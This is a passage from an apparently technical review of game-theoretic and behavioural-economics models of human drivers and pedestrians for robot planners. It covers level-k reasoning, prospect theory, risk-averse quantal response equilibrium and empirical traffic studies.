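This can change what the driver does in the merging game. Suppose a level-2 driver thinks the robot is level-0, and so merges, with probability $a$, and level-1, and so waits, with probability $1-a$. As in the randomised equilibrium, the driver is indifferent when the chance of a merge is 2/13, or about 15%, and so yields if $a$ is higher than that. Under level-k reasoning, the same driver always goes.

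Camerer and his co-authors assume that levels in the population follow a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts whose only parameter is its average. With an average of 1.5 steps, 22% of players are at level 0 and 33% at level 1. A level-2 driver assumes the other driver is at one of those two levels, so they give level 0 a probability of 40% and yield. Drivers at every higher level also yield, because they all give level 0 a probability of at least 22%.

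The alternation has disappeared, and every driver above level 0 gives way, but so does every robot above level 0. A robot would need an 84% chance that the driver will yield before it merges, and it never expects more than 78%. If both players come from this population, about 60% of encounters end with both cars standing still and about 5% end in a crash.

### The choice of level 0

The designer has to define how level-0 players act, and the behavior at every higher level depends on that definition. If level-0 players are courteous instead of pushy, a level-0 robot waits and a level-0 person yields. A level-1 person then goes and a level-2 person yields, the reverse of the table. If level-0 players choose at random, a level-1 person yields and a level-2 person goes, as in the table. We therefore can't tell how a "level-1 driver" drives until the designer has defined level 0.

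Li and colleagues, like Sankar and Han, model a level-0 driver as someone who treats other cars as stationary obstacles. This makes the driver aggressive. When another car is approaching a junction but has not yet blocked it, the level-0 driver expects that car to stay where it is, sees a clear path, and drives on.

Level-0 drivers in the 2016 traffic model never change lanes. They brake if the car ahead is close or they are catching up with it, and otherwise hold their speed. Level-1 drivers learn to drive among level-0 drivers, and level-2 drivers learn among level-1 drivers, who do change lanes. Li and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations at each traffic density and counted how often another vehicle entered the test car's safety zone. This happened more often to level-2 cars in level-1 traffic than to level-1 cars in level-0 traffic, despite the extra step of reasoning. Li and colleagues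 attribute the difference to level-1 traffic being harder to predict.

### Working out the level on the road

A robot meeting a new driver does not know the driver's level, so it holds a belief, meaning a probability for each level, and updates it as it watches. Suppose that in any given second a level-1 driver slows down with probability 0.8 and a level-2 driver with probability 0.3, and that the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in each level. Each second, the robot applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each level by the chance that a driver at that level would have done what it just saw, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the driver slows for one second, the probability of level 1 rises to 0.73. If the driver also slows in the next second, it rises to 0.88.

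If level-1 drivers eventually yield and level-2 drivers go, the robot should merge once the probability of level 1 passes 0.84. It therefore waits after one second and merges after two. A robot that planned only for the most likely level would merge after one second, when merging is worth about −2.5, so it is better to plan against the whole mixture of levels.

Li and colleagues built a driving planner that estimates another driver's level of reasoning. Before the encounter, they compute how a driver at each level would act in every state. Their simulated drivers choose actions with some randomness, which also helps the robot infer a driver's level, because a single surprising action doesn't permanently rule out a level. During the encounter, the robot updates its belief about the driver's level every second and uses model predictive control to find the actions with the highest expected reward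 over the next three seconds.

The planner also has a hard safety limit. It accepts a plan only if there is at least a 99% chance of keeping a safe distance throughout the three seconds. If the robot still gives each level a probability of 0.5, it cannot take a gap that is safe only when the driver is at level 1, whatever the reward. As the robot becomes more confident that the driver is cautious, more plans satisfy the limit.

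They simulated three situations, each with a level-1 driver and a level-2 driver:

- At a four-way junction without signals, the robot drove through first when it met the level-1 driver and gave way to the level-2 driver.
- When overtaking, the robot cut back in quickly ahead of the level-1 driver, who slowed to make room. It had to stay in the passing lane for longer beside the level-2 driver.
- On a stretch of road where it had to merge within 80 metres, the robot merged ahead of the level-1 driver and behind the level-2 driver.

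In each case the robot started with equal belief in the two levels and adjusted after watching for a few steps. These are single illustrative runs, with no collision rates and no comparison with another planner. The simulated drivers also followed exactly the two models the robot was choosing between, so the runs show that the inference works when one of the robot's models is correct, which is the easiest case.

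Sankar and Han use the robot's belief about each driver's level to decide how much room to leave. The robot plans for the worst error, within a set range, in its predictions of where other cars will be. At first it treats every driver as level 0 and uses the full range. At each step it compares the driver's actual acceleration and steering with what a driver at each level would have done, and adds a fixed amount to the probability of the closer match. As level 0 becomes less likely, the robot narrows the range and accepts tighter gaps. If drivers at both levels would have done the same thing, the belief doesn't change.

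Sankar and Han simulated a lane change on a three-lane highway. A planner that made no allowance for error collided in 21% of runs and completed the lane change in 78%. One that always used the full range collided in 1% and completed 75%. The adaptive planner collided in 2% and completed 93%, so it was nearly as safe as the full-range planner and much less conservative. However, every simulated human driver was level 1, so the robot was always right to relax. The test therefore doesn't measure how often it would relax too soon near an aggressive driver.

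### Drivers who change level

Both planners treat a driver's reasoning level as fixed. Köprülü and Yıldız (2021) argue in *Act to Reason* that this may be true at the start of an interaction, but that drivers then adapt to one another. A driver might, for example, reason carefully on an empty slip road but hardly at all in a queue.

If a driver does change level, a robot that assumes the level is fixed will be slow to update its belief. In the example above, suppose the driver slows for ten seconds and then holds their speed. The robot needs another seven seconds of evidence before the probability of level 1 drops below 0.84, and until then it still rates merging as the better choice.

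Köprülü and Yıldız also argue that keeping a belief about each driver is hard to extend to crowded roads. In their model, a driver chooses a reasoning level as though it were an action. They first train separate driving policies for levels 1, 2 and 3 by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. While one level trains, every other car is one level lower. They then train another policy to pick one of the three levels every half second, and the chosen level determines how the car accelerates, brakes or merges. The choice depends on the current gaps to nearby cars and their relative speeds, the car's own speed and lane, and the distance left to merge. It does not depend on what the other drivers did earlier.

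They tested the model with 4 to 28 cars in a simulated merge based on a stretch of Interstate 80 in California. Each entry in the table is the share of 1,050 simulated runs that ended in a collision.

| Surrounding traffic | Level-1 car | Level-2 car | Level-3 car | Car that switches levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level below the car | 1.5% | 2.3% | 2.8% | not applicable |
| Same type as the car | 20.7% | 6.9% | 4.7% | 1.2% |
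| Mixture of levels 0 to 3 | 37.1% | 3.9% | 6.1% | 1.5% |

Each fixed-level car did best in the traffic it had trained for and had more collisions among cars of its own level. The level-1 car did worst in mixed traffic, where about nine in ten of its collisions were with the car in front. Levels 1 and 3 behave identically in the two-action merging game, but here the collision rate in mixed traffic was 37.1% for level 1 and 6.1% for level 3. Keeping only one odd and one even level may therefore lose important differences when drivers can choose among many speeds and gaps.

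The car that switched levels had the fewest collisions in mixed traffic, but the comparison favoured it because it had trained in random mixtures, while each fixed-level car had trained against a single level. The highway recordings supplied the road layout and typical speeds and gaps, but the collision test did not compare the cars' decisions with those of the recorded drivers. Köprülü and Yıldız interpret the lower collision rates as a sign of greater realism. The result is good evidence that switching levels helps a simulated car avoid crashes, but it provides little evidence about whether people switch in this way.

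A robot could still use the switching policy as its human model, and would then predict that a driver's depth of reasoning changes with the traffic. But like Lerner's state-dependent β, the policy does not adjust to what a particular driver has just done.

### Fitting the levels to recorded driving

*CHARMS* brings recorded human driving into the training. The level-0 cars follow a fixed rule. Level-1 cars learn to drive among them, with a reward for their own safety, speed and comfort. Level-2 cars learn among level-1 cars, and their reward also counts how much their actions speed up or slow down the cars behind. The weight on this effect comes from social value orientation, a measure of how much someone cares about other people's outcomes compared with their own. There are eight kinds of level-2 driver, each combining one of four orientations, from competitive to altruistic, with a preference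 for either speed or safety.

Wang and colleagues then adjusted these policies to match the driving in HighD, a collection of drone footage of German highways, using a penalty to keep each policy close to its original style. They tested one of the eight, the policy for a self-interested driver who prefers speed, in 1,800 simulated episodes of 20 seconds each. Its collision rate was 0.4%, compared with 2.3% for an earlier level-k model without the adjustment and 2.2% for a model that only imitated recorded drivers.

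It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from reasoning about other drivers. The adjusted car was about 9% slower on average than the earlier level-k car, which may explain some of the difference. The surrounding cars used the intelligent driver model, which does not include reasoning about other drivers. Level 2 also differs from level 1 in both its reward and its depth of reasoning, so the two effects are mixed together.

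Wang and colleagues also used their cars to generate traffic for testing other planners. The speeds and gaps in this traffic were closer to the HighD recordings than those from four alternatives, though the human training data also came from HighD. They borrowed the Poisson distribution from cognitive hierarchy theory but applied it to social orientation instead of depth of reasoning. All the cars this distribution describes are at level 2, and none infers another driver's level.

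### Estimating the level while sharing control

In shared control, a person and a robot operate the same machine at the same time, as when someone pushes a robot arm that is also moving itself. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, September 2026) presents a method that estimates the person's level during the task. The person and the robot share a goal, which the robot knows.

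The lowest-level person works as if the robot were not there. The method computes the robot's best response to that person, then a person's best response to that robot, and repeats this until it has modeled five levels of person. Because the two players want the same thing, people at successive levels need not alternate between pushing ahead and giving way. Under certain conditions, the players' strategies approach a Nash equilibrium as the number of steps grows.

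During the task, the robot simulates what a person at each of the five levels would have done over the last fraction of a second. It compares the resulting movements with the machine's measured movement, so it doesn't need to measure how hard the person pushed. It adds up the errors for each level and gives higher probabilities to levels with smaller totals. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all five levels.

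With a quadratic approximation of future costs, this choice has an exact formula that depends only on the person's average predicted input, so it is fast to compute. Using the average is reasonable when two people pushing towards the same target differ mainly in force. It would work poorly in the merging game, where no driver does the average of yielding and going.

Ascencio Trejo and colleagues first tested the method on a standard mathematical control problem. The robot's total cost was 40.1% lower than when it responded only to the most likely level, and 27.5% lower than when it averaged its stored responses to the five levels. The robot's effort was 26, compared with 182 and 122 for the two alternatives, but the person's effort was slightly higher, at 68 compared with 65 and 62. The total cost was lower even though the robot's cost function gives the person's effort twice the weight of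 its own. Still, a user might not welcome an assistant that saves its own effort by leaving them more work.

The estimates were less accurate on a simulated two-jointed arm. When the simulated person acted at level 3 about 83% of the time, the robot gave that level a probability of only 36% after a full minute, although it still ranked level 3 first. The new method's cost on this task was 11, compared with more than 200,000 for each of the two alternatives. Such a large gap suggests that the alternatives were failing badly on the arm, so it is a poor guide to how much better the new method would be than an alternative that worked.

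No people took part in either test. The simulated person drew a new level at the start of each short interval, always with the same probabilities and from the five levels in the robot's model. The method includes a forgetting factor that can give old evidence less weight, which would help with the slow belief updates described above. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues set it to 1 in both tests, so old evidence kept its full weight, and they did not test a person whose mix of levels changes during the task.

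## What changes when the person misjudges risk?

A level-k driver makes poor choices because they mispredict what the robot will do. Another driver may know how likely the robot is to merge and still choose poorly, because they give too much weight to a small chance of a crash or care more about a loss than about an equal gain.

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a choice between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, yet people tend to take the $100. Under the noisily rational model, a person picks the gamble with probability $1/(1+e^{-4\beta})$, which is at least one half for every β from zero upwards, so noise can weaken the preference for the option with the higher average but can't reverse it. If 80 people in 100 take the sure money, the closest the model can get is β = 0, which predicts 50. With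 that β, the model also predicts that people would choose at random between $100 and nothing.

### Distorted values and distorted probabilities

Cumulative prospect theory can reverse it. The theory comes from two psychologists, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, and has two parts. A value function converts each outcome $x$ into how good or bad it feels:

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{0.88} & x\ge 0\\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & x<0\end{cases}$$

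The person measures $x$ from a reference point, such as what they have now. The curve flattens away from that point, so going from $0 to $10 feels like more than going from $100 to $110. A loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. A weighting function then replaces each probability $p$ with a decision weight:

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With γ = 0.61 for gains, a person treats a 5% chance as about 13% and an 80% chance as about 61%. For losses, γ is 0.69. Both γ values are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford.

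The table shows what each part does to Kwon's example.

| How the person judges the options | $100 for certain | 80% chance of $130 |
|---|---|---|
| Average money | 100 | 104 |
| Value function only | 57.5 | 58.0 |
| Weighting function only | 100 | 79.0 |
| Both | 57.5 | 44.0 |

With the value function alone, the gamble still comes out slightly ahead. The preference reverses because the person treats an 80% chance as if it were 61%. With both effects included, the gamble is worth about as much to them as a certain $74.

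When an option has several possible gains, the theory weights each one by $w$ of the chance of gaining at least that much, minus $w$ of the chance of gaining more. It is called "cumulative" because it applies $w$ to these combined chances. Tversky and Kahneman's earlier version transformed each probability separately and could favour an option that was plainly worse than another.

If the same amounts are losses, a sure loss of $100 has a value of about −129, and an 80% chance of losing $130 has a value of about −109. The person therefore gambles, although the gamble loses more on average. Tversky and Kahneman's participants likewise took risks in 87% of choices about likely losses but only 10% of choices about likely gains. When the chance was 10% or less, the pattern reversed, and they took risks in 78% of choices about gains and 20% of choices about losses.

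The prediction therefore depends on what the person counts as a loss, and Tversky and Kahneman had no formal theory of how people choose a reference point. At the same junction, a driver who is already late may see every second of waiting as a loss and drive recklessly, while one with time to spare may see passing first as a bonus and drive cautiously.

### Risk in the merging game

If the person sees the robot's move before responding, every outcome is certain, so prospect theory doesn't change their best response. It matters when they have to guess the robot's move. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that the robot will merge. Going is then worth 2.8 points on average and yielding 0.1, so someone who maximises their average reward goes.

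With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the 5% chance of losing 20 points counts as 11%, and the loss counts more than twice as much as an equal gain. Going has a value of about −0.8 and yielding about 0.2, so the person yields. They switch from going to yielding once the chance of a merge exceeds about 3%, instead of 15%.

That 3% may be unreliable. The weighting curve fitted the data well between 5% and 95%, but Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether. A driver who faces a 1% chance of a merge may act as if the chance were zero.

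A robot that can only watch also has trouble telling why a driver yields. The driver may be overweighting a 5% chance, or may believe that the chance is 20%. Both kinds of driver act the same way in this game, but they would respond differently if the robot made its intentions clearer.

### Drivers at a yellow light

Kwon and colleagues tested prospect theory against the noisily rational model in a survey of 30 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Participants imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Accelerating would get them a $500 ticket if the light turned red, while stopping would mean paying a fine for returning the car late.

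The chance of a red light was either 5%, which made accelerating the better choice on average, or 95%, which made stopping better. Some questions stated the chance, some implied it (for example, by reporting that the light had turned red for 19 of the last 380 cars that accelerated), and some gave no information about it. Participants answered once with an eight-second limit and once without.

Most people stopped in every condition. When the risk of a ticket was 5%, stopping was the worse choice, but it fits Tversky and Kahneman's estimates. At that risk, the ticket costs $25 on average, and a person with their median parameters would pay about $41 to avoid it. If the fine for being late is between those amounts, that person would stop even though accelerating costs less on average.

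Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the participants' choices and measured how far each model's predicted split between stopping and accelerating was from the real one. On their logarithmic scale, where lower is better, prospect theory averaged −5.7 and the noisily rational model −3.3. Prospect theory's advantage came entirely from the 5% condition. At 95%, where most people made the better choice, the two models were about equally accurate. Prospect theory also had little to explain when one option was much better than the other, since participants then chose the better one in 93% of trials.

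This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. The noisily rational model has one parameter and cannot predict that most people will choose the worse option. The prospect-theory model has six: two exponents, a loss multiplier, two weighting parameters and a rationality parameter. Kwon and colleagues scored both models on the choices they had fitted them to, so the result mainly confirms that most people chose the worse option. A follow-up with simulated drivers who wrongly accelerated at 95% risk supports this reading, because the more flexible prospect-theory model fitted them better too. The significance tests also appear to compare 30 sampled sets of fitted parameters rather than individual people, so they give little idea of how another group of drivers would behave.

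### Stacking cups with a robot arm

In the second task, a person and a robot arm built a tower from five cups, and the robot acted on its predictions of which cups the person would take. A stable tower always stood and earned 20 points. An unstable tower took less effort and earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average.

Kwon and colleagues first asked 50 people online which tower they would build. These participants learned the odds from videos in which one of five unstable towers survived, and they overwhelmingly chose the stable tower. The fitted prospect-theory model scored −8.7 on the same scale, and the noisily rational model scored −1.3.

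However, Tversky and Kahneman's estimates predict the opposite choice. A 20% chance of 105 points has a value of about 15.7, against 14.0 for a certain 20, because the theory gives extra weight to small chances of a large gain. The prediction reverses if the exponent is below about 0.81 instead of 0.88. The model matched the builders because Kwon and colleagues fitted it to them. A robot using the published parameters would have reached for the wrong cup.

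Ten people from Stanford then built towers with the real arm. Each did ten practice trials, five with each human model, and then one recorded trial with each. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisily rational robot predicted the unstable one, so it often reached for a cup the person wanted and then had to replan. With the prospect-theory robot, people finished significantly faster and the arm travelled a significantly shorter distance. They also rated their work with it as more efficient and marginally preferred it, but the other ratings, such as enjoyment, did not differ significantly.

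Kwon and colleagues treat the shorter distance as a sign of greater safety, since the arm travelled further when it interfered with the person. This measure is indirect and doesn't show how close the arm came to hitting anyone. The result is good evidence that a robot works better with people when it correctly predicts a cautious choice. It is weaker evidence for prospect theory in particular, because a robot that only remembered which tower people usually built would have reached for the same cups.

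### What the extra parameters cost

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with too little data could overfit, matching the choices it has seen but predicting new ones badly. The fairest test is to fit the models on one problem and score them on another, which they did with 17 people and two mazes. Players could see every reward but knew there was a 5% chance that they were in a second version of the maze with different rewards. The fitted prospect-theory model predicted each player's route through the other maze significantly better than the noisily rational model did.

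The players were cautious in some choices but not in others. Twelve passed up a guaranteed 2 points for a 5% chance of 25. Fifteen turned down a path with a 5% chance of losing 10 points, even though the path was slightly better on average. Overweighting small probabilities explains both choices, but a single setting for caution cannot.

Fitting the theory to an individual takes far more data than a robot gets from one encounter. Tversky and Kahneman's participants each spent three hours valuing 56 gambles and answering eight further problems. Even so, the values they gave the same gamble in two different sessions had an average correlation of only 0.55. Tversky and Kahneman also found no general trait of risk aversion, so a driver who is cautious about one kind of risk may not be cautious about another. A robot would probably have to use parameters fitted to a group, and those can transfer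 badly, as they did with the cups.

The robot also needs to know the rewards and probabilities that the person faces. It can use earlier trials to estimate how often a tower falls. In a merge, the relevant probability is the driver's belief about what the robot will do, and the robot cannot observe that belief directly.

### Risk-averse quantal response equilibrium

In the yellow-light survey, the risk came from the traffic light. In a merge, each player's risk comes from the other player. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, therefore define a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium. As in ordinary quantal response equilibrium, both players choose noisily and allow for each other's noise. They also dislike not knowing what the other will do. In one version, a player scores each action $a$ by

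$$V_\tau(a)=-\frac{1}{\tau}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\tau R(a)}\big]$$

The average is over the other player's possible actions. When τ is close to zero, the score is the ordinary average reward. As τ grows, bad outcomes count for more, until only the worst one matters. It is as if the player imagined an adversary who could change the other player's probabilities for the worse but was penalized for each change. A higher τ reduces the penalty.

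At τ = 0.1, a person who expects a 5% chance of a merge scores going at −0.06 and yielding at 0.09, so yielding scores slightly higher. This is close to what prospect theory predicts. But the formula can only model people as more cautious, so it cannot represent the maze players who tried for 25 points or a driver who gambles on a yellow light.

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (February 2026) lists the limiting cases. Without risk aversion, the result is an ordinary quantal response equilibrium. If noise is removed too, the result is a Nash equilibrium. With no noise and unlimited risk aversion, each player chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is best. In the merging game, the robot then waits and the person yields, so both cars stand still.

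### Why the equilibrium can be easier to find

The merging game is small enough to solve by hand, but no one knows a fast way to find Nash equilibria in large games where the players' interests partly conflict. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that enough noise and risk aversion together make an equilibrium fast to compute in such games.

Giving each player an imaginary adversary turns a two-player game into a four-player one. At any Nash equilibrium of the larger game, the two real players' strategies form a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium of the original game. If the players are noisy and risk-averse enough, simple learning procedures can find such an equilibrium. Each player keeps shifting towards actions that would have done better so far, and the players' average strategies approach the equilibrium.

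With logit noise and one standard way of charging the adversary, the condition for this to work is

$$\tau_R\,\tau_H\;\ge\;\beta_R\,\beta_H$$

where R is the robot and H is the person. The payoffs do not appear, so a designer can check the condition without knowing the game. When players are noisy but not risk-averse, the amount of noise needed depends on the payoffs. Risk aversion without noise is not enough, and it can even spoil helpful structure, such as one player's gain always being the other's loss.

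An equilibrium that is easy to find may still be a bad way to drive. With noise alone, at β = 0.5, the merging game has three equilibria. If both players are also strongly risk-averse, with τ = 1 in the formula for $V_\tau$, it has only one. In that equilibrium, the robot merges about once in 800 encounters and the person goes about as rarely, so both almost always stand still.

The condition applies to the robot as well as the person. A robot that maximises its average reward has τ = 0 and an infinite β, so the guarantee does not apply to it. This shortcut requires a robot that is itself noisy and risk-averse, unlike Kwon's robot, which models a cautious person without becoming cautious.

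As evidence that people might fit the theory, Mazumdar and colleagues reproduced average play in 13 laboratory games to within 1%, using parameters that satisfy their condition. But the model has four parameters that can change from game to game, and each game gives only two averages to fit, one per player. The model could therefore fit well even if it is wrong, as Haile and colleagues argued about quantal response equilibria.

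### Larger games

The 2024 method works backwards from a known final step and considers every state. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) handles two-player games with no fixed ending. It proves that a form of reinforcement learning reaches the equilibrium if the players do not give too much weight to distant rewards.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to games with too many states to list. The algorithm describes each state by a limited set of features and assumes that rewards and movements between states depend linearly on them. The paper bounds the total amount players could gain by deviating during learning. This bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, plus a term for approximation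 errors.

They also prove that a small error in the estimated payoffs causes only a small change in the equilibrium. This is not true of Nash equilibria. Suppose two players each earn 1 if both choose A, α if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. A rule that picks the better-paying equilibrium switches from A to B as α passes 1, so a tiny error in estimating α can change both players' choices.

Gonzales and colleagues tested the algorithm on a moving version of the stag hunt, a game where two players who hunt a stag together get 4 each, and a player who hunts one alone gets nothing. A player who hunts a hare gets 2 whatever the partner does. The least risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag and earned a team return of about 60. The most risk-averse learned to hunt hare and earned about 20, but they lost little when their partner behaved erratically. In the experiments, a lower τ means more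 risk aversion, the reverse of the paper's definition, which makes the results harder to compare with the theory.

Risk aversion reduced reward less in the cooking game Overcooked, where agents at most levels of risk aversion earned about as much with their training partners as agents that were noisy but not risk-averse. When the partner repeated one fixed action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their reward, while the Nash and noisy agents kept less than 40%. The noisy agents also did no better than the Nash agents with unfamiliar partners, so Gonzales and colleagues credit risk aversion for the improvement. All of these partners were trained programs, and the disruptions were much simpler than the ways a person might depart from a plan.

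## How well do game models predict real drivers and pedestrians?

Researchers have tested most of these human models on simulated drivers or on people making choices in a laboratory. Such tests cannot show whether people in ordinary traffic anticipate each other's reactions, as players in a game do, or only avoid each other. They also leave open whether a richer model predicts people well enough to justify the extra computation.

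*Choose Your Game Wisely* (2026) searches six collections of recorded traffic trajectories for moments when one vehicle's behaviour changes because of another. Some pairs of vehicles respond to each other simultaneously, while others respond in sequence, more often in a stable order than an alternating one. The paper concludes that different games suit different encounters. But a driver who brakes by reflex whenever a car pulls in ahead would also produce a stable order, so the timing alone doesn't show that drivers anticipate anything.

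### Fitting a game to drivers in Washington

A stronger test is to fit a game to some drivers and see whether it predicts other drivers better than a model without one. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, using video of evening rush-hour traffic at four junctions in Washington, D.C. In a differential game, players choose continuous motion instead of picking from a few actions. Each driver in this game is penalized for things like leaving the lane, braking hard, following too closely or being on course for a collision. Ten numbers describe each driver, including their preferred speed and how late they notice what others are doing. The researchers searched for the values at which the game's Nash equilibrium best reproduced each recorded trajectory. They use the equilibrium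 to compute how a conflict resolves, and do not claim that drivers solve games.

They compared the game with four other models:

- An independent version has the same costs, but each driver plans around a fixed forecast of the others. This treats people as predict-then-plan drivers.
- In a cooperative version, all the drivers minimise the sum of their costs.
- A model based on inverse reinforcement learning has one reward for all drivers and assumes that the other vehicles hold their speed and direction.
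- SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, has hand-written rules for following and giving way. Khakpour and colleagues calibrated it to the same recordings.

The game, independent and cooperative versions reproduced the trajectories used to fit them about equally well, with mean errors of 1.00, 1.03 and 1.05 metres. Each version had ten adjustable parameters per driver, so a close fit is not surprising. Their accuracy diverged when they were used to predict drivers outside the fitting data. Khakpour and colleagues divided 370 encounters, involving 819 vehicles, into ten parts and predicted each part using average parameter values from the other nine. The models were given each vehicle's starting state and route, but not how far along the route it would get. The table gives the average position error in metres. A partner is a vehicle ahead or on a crossing path within 20 metres.

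| Model | All 819 vehicles | 521 with a partner | 298 without a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game (Nash equilibrium) | 7.45 | 7.62 | 7.16 |
| Independent | 7.78 | 8.09 | 7.23 |
| Cooperative | 7.77 | 8.04 | 7.31 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 8.38 | 8.55 | 8.10 |
| SUMO | 11.06 | 10.68 | 11.72 |

The game model was significantly more accurate than every alternative. The independent and cooperative versions are the most informative comparisons because they differ from the game model only in how drivers account for each other. The game model was more accurate than the independent version by 0.47 metres for vehicles with a partner and 0.07 metres for those without. It was more accurate than the cooperative version by 0.42 and 0.15 metres, respectively. This is good evidence that drivers anticipate each other while pursuing their own goals.

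Replacing fixed forecasts with a game reduced the average error by only about 4%. Information about a vehicle's progress made a much larger difference. On a separate set of 96 vehicles, the game's error was 7.4 metres with only the route as input, 4.3 metres with the vehicle's final position added, and 2.5 metres with the arrival time as well. About 90% of the squared error lay along the vehicle's path, so the model usually predicted the right path but the wrong timing, partly because the recordings don't include the traffic lights.

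When the models were given the end location, the game had no clear advantage in predicting position. All five models had mean position errors between 4.1 and 4.4 metres, and none of the differences was significant. Even SUMO, by far the least accurate model in the table, had a slightly lower position error than the game, by at most 0.22 metres. The game still predicted speeds and accelerations much better than SUMO.

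The equilibrium the solver finds depends on its starting guess. Given the end location, the game predicted the right passing order for seven of the eight pairs in which one car waited for a gap. That is encouraging, but eight pairs are too few to show that the solver reliably finds the equilibrium drivers choose.

### What the recordings could not determine

Adding a perception delay significantly improved the model's fit to drivers whose own delay had been estimated, but it did not help predict new drivers. The median fitted delay was 1.3 seconds. Giving a new driver the average delay for their group raised the error from 7.42 to 7.66 metres, so Khakpour and colleagues set the delay to zero when predicting new drivers. A robot would likewise not know the delay of a driver it had just met. Removing every cost term that depends on other vehicles made no significant difference on the 96 new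 vehicles, although a sample of that size could easily miss a small effect.

The recordings contain few conflicts as sharp as the one in the merging game. Vehicles on crossing paths were typically on course to pass 9 to 13 metres apart, while the penalty for a predicted conflict matters only within about 3 metres. For 71% of the drivers tested, the data were insufficient to determine how strongly they avoided a collision course.

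Khakpour and colleagues tested different settings of their model by simulating 93 encounters in which two cars would reach the same point within two seconds of each other. With a moderate weight on avoiding conflicts, 43% ended in a collision. A higher weight, together with a larger penalty on sharp steering, reduced this to 12%, and a stiffer barrier around each car reduced it to zero. The researchers chose these settings to meet targets for safety and comfort because the settings could not be estimated from the recordings. Similarly, a planner for the merging game might learn from data that a driver prefers going first to yielding, but have to guess the payoff of −20 for a crash. The model's predictions are therefore least certain in close encounters, where a robot most needs good ones.

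### Pedestrians who play chicken

Close encounters are rare in recordings, but experimenters can create them with a robot slow enough to be safe. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, had 27 people each cross the path of a small self-driving car 20 times. If a car always stops, pedestrians learn that they can walk out in front of it, and the car can get stuck. Soni and Fox wanted to know whether a car could avoid this by sometimes refusing to yield.

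The car used a model called Sequential Chicken, which divides each player's path into boxes and time into turns. On each turn, both players simultaneously choose either to move two boxes or to slow down and move one. If only one slows, the other passes first. If they make the same choice, they stay on course to collide and play again from closer in. The model counts a crash as a fixed number of seconds lost by each player, so crashes and delays can be compared directly. It works backwards from the collision point, treating each turn as a two-by-two game like the merging game and using the equilibrium in which both players randomise. The probability of slowing on each turn rises towards one half as the players get closer.

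The car's top speed was 0.2 metres per second. To match it, participants had to take small steps and put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of normal walking speed. A passenger could stop the car at any time by releasing a switch. After each crossing, the experimenter started the car closer if the pedestrian had passed first and further away if the car had, which produced more close contests. The pair were on course to collide at 572 recorded moments. The pedestrian slowed immediately at 26% of these moments and passed first after 57% of them.

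The probability that a pedestrian had slowed at some point followed an S-shaped curve, rising from almost zero at 4 metres from the collision point to almost one at the point itself. Sequential Chicken reproduced this curve closely with a crash cost of three seconds. The shape alone is weak evidence for the model, because almost any rule that makes people more likely to slow as they get closer will produce a similar curve. Soni and Fox did not fit a competing model, though they have released the data so that others can. The model also fits poorly in the last metre, where it predicts that about half of pedestrians will slow on a given turn, but nearly all of them did. Soni and Fox consider this unimportant in practice because few people got that close without having slowed already.

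Three seconds of delay is a very low value to put on being hit by a car. Soni and Fox suggest that the car was too slow to do much harm, that the passenger could stop it, and that people may have been avoiding the discomfort of a near miss more than an actual collision. Earlier experiments with board games and virtual reality also gave surprisingly low values. The passenger had to make an emergency stop three times, and the participants involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would otherwise have been less aggressive.

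The result is also hard to interpret as an equilibrium because the car and the participants weighed a crash differently. The car chose its speed as though a crash were as bad as a 100-second delay. It therefore slowed often enough that a pedestrian who weighed a crash the same way would do equally well by slowing or walking on. A pedestrian who knew this but considered a crash only as bad as a three-second delay would generally do better to keep walking. The participants' behaviour fits an equilibrium against a car that gave a crash the same low weight as they did, rather than against the car they met. Soni and Fox acknowledge the mismatch and propose modelling each player's uncertainty about how bad the other considers a crash.

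The experiment is a proof of concept. It shows that the controller can run on a real vehicle with real people, and that people yield in roughly the expected pattern at very low speed when nobody can swerve. The published curves pool all the crossings, so they don't show whether people changed their behaviour as they got to know the car.

### Drivers who cut in

A similar contest occurs at highway speeds when a driver moves into a short gap and forces the car behind to brake. In *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, Song (2026) tried to predict these cut-ins using HighD, the German drone recordings that Wang and colleagues used to train CHARMS. The model had to predict whether a driver alongside a gap of 1 to 4.5 seconds would move into it within three seconds. Drivers stayed in their lane in about 78.5% of these cases.

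Song combined quantal response equilibrium with inverse reinforcement learning in four versions, with 15 to 36 parameters. The most accurate version was right 76.4% of the time, which is worse than always predicting that the driver will stay in their lane. Song notes that the training deliberately gave up some overall accuracy to catch more cut-ins. This is reasonable for a robot, since missing a cut-in may be much worse than braking unnecessarily. But the most accurate version still caught only 24% of cut-ins, and about half of its cut-in predictions were correct. A 33-parameter version that also used the previous half-second of driving caught 49%, and 42% of its cut-in predictions were correct.

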